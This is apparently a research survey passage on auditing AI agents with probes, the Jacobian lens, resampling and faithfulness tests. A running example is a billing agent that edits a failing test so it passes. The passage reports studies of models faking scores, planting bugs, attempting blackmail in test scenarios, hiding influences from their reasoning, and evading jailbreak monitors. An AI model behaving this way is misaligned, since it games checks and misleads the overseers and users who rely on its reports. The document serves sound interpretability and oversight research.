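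On Qwen3-14B, the monitors using the original computation reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.95 for those using the single message or the added system prompt and 0.88 for those using the paraphrase. Across all the tests, monitors using the original computation scored at most 0.014 higher than the best monitors using an altered copy. The monitors could therefore detect most of the same things without the original hidden states. The advantage was larger for exchanges in which a paraphrase changed the model's behaviour. The billing run may well be such a case, since a slightly different request could have led the agent to repair the function. But the models in these experiments wrote no reasoning and answered with a single token, so the results may not hold for long agent runs.

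Oldfield and colleagues also tried a much smaller measurement, a single number giving the gap between the model's scores for its two possible answers. It had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 across four models in the test with hints. The gap is easy to log wherever an agent faces a clear choice, but it was less useful for the exchanges that a paraphrase would change.

### Changing the hidden state to see what the model uses

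A probe can detect information that the model computes and then ignores. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden state in the middle of a run and see whether the output changes. They can remove a direction u of length one,

h′ = h − (u·h)u,

or add some amount of it. They can also exchange one concept for another and leave the rest of the state alone.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses all three operations on Claude models. It first looks for the concepts a model is ready to put into words. The researchers measured how a small change to the hidden state at layer ℓ and token t affects the last layer's hidden states at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

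J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(last layer, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying a hidden state by J(ℓ) estimates its typical effect on the last layer. The model's usual output matrix, U, then turns the result into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary:

scores = softmax(U × norm(J(ℓ)h)).

Softmax converts scores to probabilities, just as it does for the model's next token, and norm rescales the vector. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens. Its table of weights, UJ(ℓ), has one row for every vocabulary entry, but an operator could log just the ten highest-scoring words.

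For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 prompts that needed one unstated step. The new answer ranked first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When they asked Sonnet to think of a sport and name it, it named soccer, but after a swap it named rugby.

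The directions that the lens finds account for a small part of the hidden state. The researchers split their concept vectors into the part made up of lens directions, which held about 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the lens part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same overall strength. This matters for log design because a common way to compress data is to keep the directions along which it varies most, and a W chosen this way could discard much of what governs the model's reports.

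Another experiment shows that a representation can be present without affecting how the model does a task. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates whatever they asked the model to do. When they replaced this representation with the one for French, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so it must have used some other representation of the language for that task. A log of lens words would have shown "Spanish" for every task, including the continuation, where that representation made no difference.

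The paper likens these representations to a "global workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness for a small store of information that many brain processes can use. To see what depends on them, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. In the heaviest version of the test, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, which is consistent with written steps replacing internal ones.

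The lens has also shown suggestive words in coding runs similar to the billing run. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score, it edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as it typed the false values. In another run, it failed to find a bug and decided to plant one, and the lens showed "panic" and then "fake". Such words need careful reading because they can be ambiguous. In a different test, where the model could blackmail an executive, "fake" and "fictional" appeared because it had recognised the situation as artificial. If "fake" appeared during the billing agent's edit, it could mean that the agent was faking the repair or that it suspected the task was an exercise.

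An absence of suspicious words would also be weak evidence. The lens can only show concepts that have a single token of their own, and the researchers warn that a well-practised behaviour might bypass these representations. That warning could apply to making a failing test pass, which is among the most practised things a coding agent does.

### From use in general to the cause of one action

A representation that a model uses in many runs may not have caused its behavior in this one. To test whether the "test is out of date" direction caused the billing edit, an auditor would replay the run from just before the edit, perhaps 200 times unchanged and 200 times with that direction removed. If the agent edited the test in 120 of the unchanged replays and in 30 of the others, the direction made the edit more likely. The auditor should also try removing random directions of the same size, to check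 whether any disturbance would have the same effect. If removing the direction made no difference, it could still have contributed to the original edit, because the model might have made the same edit for another reason once the direction was gone.

In the blackmail test, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for recognising an artificial scenario, it attempted it in 13 of 180. Recognising the scenario as artificial therefore helped prevent blackmail, but other factors did too, since the model still declined in most runs.

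Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combined two methods to explain one odd answer from Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

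Because a verbaliser can invent things, the researchers checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for "ends in 91", which was active while the model read the question, contributed more to the output than one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. An auditor of the billing run could likewise use descriptions to form a hypothesis about the edit, then test it with a separate method. This check requires access to the model as well as the log.

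### Probes in production

Companies already use probes on live traffic, but to catch misuse by customers rather than to explain an agent's decisions. Kramár and colleagues built probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's hidden states and detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. Detection is hard because legitimate security work can look much like an attack, and the researchers treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

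Their main difficulty was prompt length. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that hid an attack in a large amount of code. Comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
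| Highest-scoring token (MultiMax) | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging token scores fails because a long prompt dilutes the scores of a short attack. If 50 tokens of an attack each score 10 and the other 899,950 tokens score 0, the average is about 0.0006. Taking the highest score instead keeps the 10, but a single harmless token can then cause a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a harmless 900,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm about 59% of the time. One version of the highest-score probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

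As a compromise, the researchers chose a probe for further experiments that computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages, so one stray token has less influence. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

Changes in the kind of input also caused errors. The averaging linear probe missed 70% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, while the selected probe missed 2.4%. But the selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as parts of a story, and 26% of those that built up gradually over several turns. A company can send the uncertain cases to a full language model. One combination of a probe and a language model made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone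 at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, finds the same divide between simple and advanced methods. Developers have begun to use linear probes for some production purposes. More advanced methods of examining a model's internals are used experimentally in audits but, according to the report, are too immature for broad safety-critical use.

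The step that matters may also be a small part of a very long agent run. In the billing run, the edit is one short tool call. If the logging software stored only an average score for the whole run, a high score at that call could barely change the average, because the run has thousands of ordinary tokens. Storing scores for each token or short window would preserve the high score and show where in the reasoning the score began to rise.

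## Finding the step at which the answer was settled

With a score for every token, an auditor can look for the point at which the billing agent's choice stopped being open. Let p(t) be the probability, given the first t parts of a run, that the model will end with the answer it actually gave. For a threshold τ, the settled point is

s(τ) = the smallest t for which p(j) ≥ τ at every j from t to the end.

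*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's commitment to an answer in almost the same way. It sets the threshold τ above 0.5 so that two answers can never exceed it at once, and leaves the commitment point undefined if no answer stays above τ to the end.

Suppose an auditor splits a run's reasoning into ten equal parts and gets these values, which are invented:

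| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(t) | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A threshold of 0.8 puts the settled point at the third part, and a threshold of 0.9 puts it at the fourth. If someone reading only the text becomes confident of the answer at the eighth part, the gap at the 0.8 threshold is five parts, or half the run. Reasoning text is performative if it treats the question as still open during such a gap.

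The probability has to stay above the threshold. If it had reached 0.85 in the second part and fallen to 0.4 in the fifth, the second part would not count as the settled point. The settled point can therefore be identified only after the agent has finished reasoning, because the probability may fall before then. This makes the measure suitable for audits, whereas a live monitor can only show that the probability has been high for a while.

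### Three ways to obtain the probabilities

The oldest method is to interrupt the model and make it answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, gave the model only the part before the cut, and asked for the most likely answer. On three sets of school science questions, the full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. The chains averaged four sentences, far fewer than current models write.

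In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a newer version of forced answering. They inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, began the answer for the model, and read the probabilities of the letters A to D. Each interruption takes only about ten tokens, according to *Intra-request branch orchestration for efficient LLM reasoning* (2025).

The weakness of forcing an early answer is that the model would not have stopped there by itself. In two of the smaller models that Boppana and colleagues tested, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, when the model should have been closer to its final answer. They suggest that an interrupted model may build a plausible answer from whatever it was just working on. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) give another reason to distrust text that a model did not produce itself.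 They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into reasoning that was leading to blackmail in a test scenario. Sentences written by hand or copied from other runs barely changed how often the model committed blackmail. Sentences the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and some stopped the blackmail altogether.

The second method is to train a probe on runs whose final answers are known, then apply it at every token of a new run. Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes on reasoning cut off at random points, so that the probes would work anywhere in a run. For DeepSeek-R1, the best probe predicted the model's answer to four-option questions with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions. A linear probe that read one token at a time reached 32%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%. The answer can therefore be read from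 the hidden states, but not reliably from any single token.

A probe needs training runs from the same model and, in this design, a fixed list of answers. A low score is ambiguous, because the model may be undecided or the probe may be failing to detect its decision. Single-token scores are also noisy. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that theirs moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so hardly any run would stay above a threshold. They got a stable curve by pooling the hidden states of all tokens so far, but pooling can distort the timing. If the raw scores were 0 for the first half of a run and 1 for the second, their running average would reach only 0.5 by the end, and an auditor using it would not find a settled point.

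The third method is resampling. The auditor keeps the run up to some point, lets the model continue from there many times, and counts how often it reaches the same answer. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations from each sentence. Resampling avoids the artificial interruption because the model continues in its own words, but at that rate a run of 50 sentences needs 5,000 continuations. Boppana and colleagues think a thorough analysis like this takes too much computation for the largest models.

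The counts also vary by chance. Suppose the true probability is 0.85 at ten successive points. With 100 continuations at each, the estimate will fall below 0.8 at least once nearly half the time, and the settled point will then be placed too late.

The methods can disagree even when each works correctly, because they measure different things. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 × 24 × 13, and almost always gets 5,304 when it writes out the working. Resampling from the first token would give 5,304 a probability of about 0.99. But if the model were forced to answer at that token, it would usually be wrong, and a probe would probably find no trace of 5,304 in the hidden states. Resampling would place the settled point before the calculation, even though the written steps produced the answer. An early settled point from resampling alone is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning didn't contribute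 to the answer, and any settled-point tag in the record should include the method as well as the threshold.

### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues compared probes and forced answers with a monitor that read only the text. They ran DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning up to a given step and named the answer the model seemed likely to give, or replied "N/A".

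On MMLU, probes and forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor needed much more of the text. On GPQA, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually. The paper summarises this as the difference between the rates at which the monitor and the other methods improved over the run. A difference near zero means that the answer became clear in the text at about the same rate as in the internal signal.

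| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is stark for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for gpt-oss-120b, so even on a hard question the text can reveal the answer later than the hidden states do. Some of the monitor's lag may also come from caution, because it was instructed that "N/A" was better than guessing too early.

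In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 runs on MMLU (41%), the probe assigned the final answer a probability of at least 90% from the first step to the last, so the settled point at 0.9 was the start of the run. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence was above 90% before the reasoning began, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

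When the same model answered a Python question, the probe reached 90% for an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Anyone who treated the answer as settled when the probe first reached 90% would have recorded the wrong one.

Such turning points are some evidence that the text reflects real changes. Backtracking, sudden realisations and second thoughts appeared in 2.0% of steps in the runs where the probe was confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps in the other runs. But the researchers found no consistent order between a shift in the probe and a turning point in the text. Which came first varied with the model, the questions and the size of the window they searched. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the answer changed where "wait, actually" appears.

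Researchers can also use the probe to measure how much the later text contributes to accuracy. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On the hard questions in GPQA, a threshold of 80% kept the same share of accuracy and saved half of the tokens, so much of the text still came after the answer was readable.

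The gap can arise without any intention to mislead. Boppana and colleagues point out that developers mainly reward reasoning models for the final answer, and such training does little to encourage stating the answer early or being brief. The gap also depends on the model. In smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the answers to MMLU questions became readable later, presumably because those models had learned less and needed more reasoning to reach an answer.

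### Answers that are readable before any reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no question and computed a difference-of-means direction between runs that ended in "yes" and runs that ended in "no". The table shows their results averaged over the five models.

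| Task | AUROC before any reasoning | Gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

The answer was hardest to predict on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, as one would expect if the models worked out those answers in the text. But reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the answer was usually predictable beforehand. Even with an early reading of 0.9, reasoning could still correct some of the answers.

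To test whether the direction influenced the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the hidden states at every token the model generated. This changed answers more often than adding random directions of the same size did. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, another version of the study, reports that answers changed over 50% of the time. In one case, a model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible, but with the direction added, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. Cox and colleagues were still adding the direction when the model wrote its final answer, so it may have acted partly on that last choice and not on an earlier decision. The method had little success on the one reasoning model they tried.

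The same study shows that a predictable answer can still change. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers supplied reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed its answer to more than half of the anachronism questions, even though the models did not need their reasoning on that task.

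Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a task closer to what agents do. They trained linear probes at several points in each run to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool or reply without one, using two models (Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B) and two benchmarks. Before the first reasoning token, the AUROC was above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The earliest prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time.

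Always guessing the more common of the two possible decisions would match at least half of the time, so these figures should be compared with that baseline. Many of the test requests also came with tools that plainly did not fit, so a probe could have scored well by detecting the mismatch, which anyone could also see by reading the prompt.

Steering gives stronger evidence that the early signal affects the decision. At the highest strength, with reasoning on, it reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and which way the decision was steered. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music, but with steering it produced reasoning that led it to set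 the volume to 100.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues instead predicted whether a response would be harmful or a mathematical answer wrong. Predictions of harm improved as the model wrote more. Predictions of mathematical errors were nearly as good after 5% of the reasoning as after all of it. The classifier may have picked up signs that the problem was one the model tends to get wrong, so this result doesn't show that the model had already settled on a wrong answer.

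### Answers that form during the reasoning

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied problems that a model cannot answer from memory. In a typical problem, "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", the model writes that B is 5 and then that A is 6. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable, token position and layer, and looked for the first position at which a probe exceeded 90% accuracy on new problems. Unlike the settled point, this position is calculated across many problems, and accuracy may fall afterwards.

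Before the reasoning began, the best probes on Qwen2.5-7B read B correctly in 50.5% of problems and A in 17.9%. During the reasoning, these figures rose to 100% and 97.4%. Eight other models also reached the threshold only after they started writing. Replacing hidden states in the written steps with states from another problem could change the final answer, while replacing states in the question had little effect.

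These models solved nearly all of the problems, so resampling would have put the point at which the answer was settled at the start of every run, although the probes show that the answer was not yet present at that point.

An earlier version of the study shows the risk of relying on a single probe result. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024) reported that probes could read B before the reasoning in 99.7% of problems, and concluded that models solve one-step sums in advance. For the later version, the researchers made sure that no sum appeared in both the training and the test problems, so that a probe could not just memorise the results. This may explain why the finding changed, since only 110 sums and differences of two single digits have a single-digit result, which is not many to memorise.

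The earlier version also includes a test of what the model relies on. The researchers altered the question's hidden states to imply one value of B and forced the written steps to state another. The final answer followed the written steps in all 2,000 test problems.

Kudo and colleagues see no real conflict with Cox and colleagues' results, since a model can judge a sports sentence from what it already knows, and the early probes were weak on logical deduction. The agent could do the billing run without written reasoning, so that run is probably more like the sports task than like logical deduction.

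### A model that changes its mind twice

Suppose the billing agent can either edit the test or repair the function, and its probability of editing the test changes over ten parts as follows: 0.85, 0.88, 0.45, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60, 0.85, 0.93, 0.96, 0.98. At a threshold of 0.8, the settled point is the seventh part. An auditor who stored only the settled point would conclude that the agent chose late and miss that it had favoured the same choice at the start.

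Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues therefore also count how often the leading answer changes and how often a former leader comes back. This trace has two changes and one return. For questions with a known correct answer, they call it a rescue when the correct answer starts behind and finishes in front, a detour when it leads, loses the lead and regains it, and an escape when it leads at first but not at the end. A log of the model's uncertainty alone would not distinguish these patterns, because the model is equally uncertain whether it gives 90% to editing the test and 10% to repairing the function or the reverse.

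A late change of answer is not always an improvement. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) sampled completions from intermediate points in models' reasoning and took the most common answer. On one set of competition mathematics problems, this was up to 13% more accurate than using the original run's final answer.

An auditor also cannot fill in a missing trace from a model's typical behavior. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen models on four benchmarks with a threshold of 0.8. Even within a single model and benchmark, the settled point had a standard deviation of about a third of the run's length.

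Some runs have no turning point. When Macar and colleagues gave a model hints towards wrong answers, they found that the hint's influence usually built up gradually over the reasoning rather than jumping at any one sentence. In such a run, the settled point is only where a gradual increase crosses the threshold, so an auditor should not single out the sentence there as the cause.

### An answer that is guessable from the start

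If 95 out of 100 agents given the billing request would edit the test, the probability of that edit starts at about 0.95, so the settled point is the first part of the run at either threshold. That early point reflects the task and how the model usually behaves, and it is little evidence about whether the reasoning in this run made any difference.

The auditor can measure the starting level by resampling from the prompt alone. If that level is already above the threshold, the settled point is uninformative and the record should note this. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would not help much, because 100 continuations cannot reliably distinguish 0.98 from 0.99.

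A better test adapts Cox and colleagues' experiment with mistaken reasoning. The auditor replaces the remark about renewal dates with an argument that the function is wrong, and lets the agent continue. If the agent repairs the function, its choice still depended on what it had written, even though the choice was easy to predict. If it edits the test anyway, the result is harder to interpret, because Macar and colleagues found that models often disregard sentences they did not write. The auditor should therefore look for continuations in which the agent comes to doubt the function on its own, and count how many end with it repairing the function and how many with it editing the test.

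### An agent with no list of answers

An agent's answer is a series of actions, and the exact text can differ from run to run. One solution is to ask about a single decision, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did with tool calls. Another is to sort the outcomes. In their blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues had a language model assign each continuation to one of six categories, ranging from explicit blackmail through veiled threats and whistleblowing to acceptance.

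For the billing run, an auditor might sort 100 continuations from each of two points. These counts are invented.

| Outcome | After the test result | After the remark about renewal dates |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the test | 46 | 93 |
| Repairs the function | 38 | 3 |
| Asks the developer | 9 | 3 |
| Something else | 7 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the agent had not settled on editing the test when it received the result, but it had after the remark. If the auditor merged the first two rows into "changes a file to make the test pass", the counts would be 84 and 96, and the agent would already have settled when it received the result. Merging categories never moves the settled point later, because a broader outcome is at least as probable as any outcome within it. The auditor should therefore choose categories that match the question, and fix them before looking at the counts. The customers billed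 for one day too few would want to know why the agent changed the test instead of the function, so those two outcomes have to stay separate.

Resampling an agent also means running its tools again. Each continuation needs its own copy of the files as they were at the step where it begins, restored from the record. If a continuation would send an email or charge a card, the auditor has to simulate the result, and a poor simulation could change what the agent does next.

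The trace for each decision should stop at the tool call that carries it out. Once the agent has changed 31 to 30, the probability that it will edit the test is 1, and including later steps would make the decision seem to have been settled earlier in the run than it was. The auditor should also measure the probability just before and just after each tool result, because a jump when "expected 31, got 30" arrives comes from new information and not from anything the agent wrote.

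## Deciding whether the later reasoning is a rationalisation

Finding the step t at which the model settled its answer may not be enough to show that the text after t is a rationalisation. An auditor might argue that it is enough, because the later text is presented as the reason for the answer, and a reason cannot produce an answer that already exists. By that argument, if the billing agent was already 97% likely to edit the test at "got 30", its remark about renewal dates was an excuse.

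Reasoning that comes after a model has reached an answer isn't necessarily a rationalisation, because it can still check, explain or change that answer. A model that has multiplied 17 × 24 × 13 and got 5,304 may multiply the numbers again in another order, which could have exposed a mistake even though it did not produce the answer. Later text may also correctly explain a quick judgement. A model trained on a lot of billing code might recognise an out-of-date test from "expected 31, got 30" alone, and only then write out the rule it had recognised. Later text can also overturn an answer, as it did when DeepSeek-R1 noticed at step 38 that its question was about Python 3. If the question had been about Python 2, the same rereading would have changed nothing, and an auditor might have mistaken it for padding.

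Timing can also mislead in the other direction. In the resampling example, the agent decided on the edit only after writing the remark about renewal dates, so an auditor who relied on timing alone would conclude that the remark wasn't a rationalisation. But if training had rewarded the agent for getting tests to pass, that reward might be why it wrote the remark.

### Three conditions

Three things together would justify calling a piece of reasoning a rationalisation:

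- Something outside the stated reasons fixed the answer.
- The text leaves that influence out, or denies that it had any effect.
- Changing the stated reasons would not change the answer.

Each condition excludes a case that isn't rationalisation. If nothing outside the stated reasons influenced the agent, the text may just be a late account of a sound judgement. If the agent wrote that changing one number was the quickest way to pass, it may have reasoned poorly, but it hid nothing. And if the agent would have repaired the function on learning that the renewal rule was false, then the rule affected its decision, whatever first led it to consider the edit.

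Readers cannot tell whether reasoning is a rationalisation from how well it is written. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies reasoning written entirely after the answer is known. A model receives a question and its answer and writes reasoning to connect them, so that developers can train other models on that reasoning. Such reasoning does not necessarily look worse or end in a wrong answer.

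*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested whether stated reasons affect actions by changing the reasoning of agents that move log files. Each test paired a version in which a file was locked with one in which it was unlocked. When the agents reasoned for themselves, they never moved the locked file. When given reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. In those cases the action depended on the text, so tagging the reasoning as a rationalisation would have been wrong.

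*Project Ariadne* (2026) reports a contrasting case, in which researchers forced an agent to start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change and its final answer barely changed. The paper takes this as evidence that the reasoning was a justification added afterwards. But the agent may have detected the false premise and corrected for it, as a careful reasoner should. An answer that stays the same when the stated reasons change meets one of the three conditions for rationalisation, but the other two still need evidence.

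Editing the text also makes reasoning look more influential than it is. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small models chains of two to six made-up facts to look up and had them write down each step. In one test, they edited a step in the text. In the other, they left the text alone and replaced the hidden states at that step with those from a run where the step had a different result. They counted how often the final answer changed to the one the new step implied. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed this way in 88.2% of cases when they edited the text and 76.9% when they replaced the hidden states. On two-step chains, which were the easiest, the gap was 20 percentage points.

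One explanation is that a model shown an edited transcript rereads and follows it, even if its own reasoning was different. An auditor who relies on text edits will therefore miss some rationalisations. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on what it had written, and on six-step chains, replacing a step's hidden states redirected the answer only 29.7% of the time. These tests used artificial lookup tasks, and the results may differ for mathematics or code.

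A resemblance between the reasoning and the model's internal concepts is even weaker evidence. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured whether a chain of thought involved the same internal concepts as a direct answer. Separately, they removed the shared concepts and measured how far the answer's probability fell. The two kinds of measurement diverged, and the researchers conclude that judging faithfulness requires measuring the effect of removing the concepts.

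### The hint experiment

In an ordinary run, nobody knows which outside influence to look for. Researchers get round this by planting one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did so with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question with no hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
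3. If the answer moves to the hinted option, the run counts as influenced.
4. A judge reads the reasoning from each influenced run and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced runs that acknowledge the hint.

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). According to Young, the paper showed that cues such as a pattern in the positions of earlier correct answers changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic then tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

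Young's hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 hinted runs. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size predicted the rate poorly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were blunter, the judge was more lenient or the provider had updated the model.

The choice of judge also matters a lot. Young scored the same runs in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, software searched for telltale words, and a panel of three models judged the runs where it found none.

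| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

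The gap is widest for the expert's opinion. A model can write that a professor favours B, add that it will work the problem out for itself, and then argue for B. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, although the model has denied the influence. A tag is more useful if it records whether the model admits that the influence affected its answer.

Young's results also support keeping both the reasoning text and the agent's closing message. In a rough keyword count, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its final answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) likewise found that models can act on one line of reasoning and then give a different one to explain the answer.

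A single pair of runs cannot prove that a hint caused an answer, since the model might have given that answer anyway on another try. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore compares rates over many runs. Let a be the share of runs that give the hinted answer with the hint, and b the share that give it without. Then

share of hinted answers due to the hint ≥ (a − b) / a.

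Suppose 80 of 100 runs choose B with the hint and 20 of 100 without it. At least 60 of those 80 answers, or 75%, are due to the hint. Up to 20 would have been B anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on a recent model, uses the same approach, sampling 30 responses with each influence and 30 without. Both Beam and GLM-5.3-Flash, the model the report compares it with, scored low on monitorability for conformity.

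### Subtler influences on newer models

Planted hints have become less useful because recent models often ignore them. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and instead tests for influences that come from a model's own preferences. In one task, a user asks how many spots all living giraffes have, and adds that a good cause will receive a donation if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold. When the estimate had to be under 40 million to trigger the donation, Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million. It then lowered its assumptions in stages, which brought the estimate to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. Before it reached 36 million, the summary of its reasoning described 48 million as its honest answer however the user framed the question. A Qwen model given a similar bet wrote openly that it should aim for the good cause.

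The Claude run shows why an auditor should also examine the reasoning before the settled point. The exact estimate kept changing almost to the end, so its settled point would come late. But the direction stayed fixed, and each revision came with its own plausible reason.

Betley and colleagues also tested agents by asking Claude Code and Codex to grade answers in a spreadsheet. Labels attributed the answers to different models, although a single model had written them all. Every agent gave higher scores to answers labelled as the work of more capable models, and the agents' messages to the user mostly gave no sign that the labels had mattered. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. An auditor with a complete record could run the same kind of test by changing the labels and comparing the grades.

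Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, slipped irrelevant details into prompts for seven reasoning models. For example, a user choosing a flight might mention in passing that people have criticised one airline's labour practices. A monitor based on GPT-5 read the reasoning and knew exactly which detail to look for. The share of changed decisions in which it detected the influence depended on the task:

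| Task | Influence detected |
|---|---|
| Everyday choice between two options | 16% |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients or poems | 57% |
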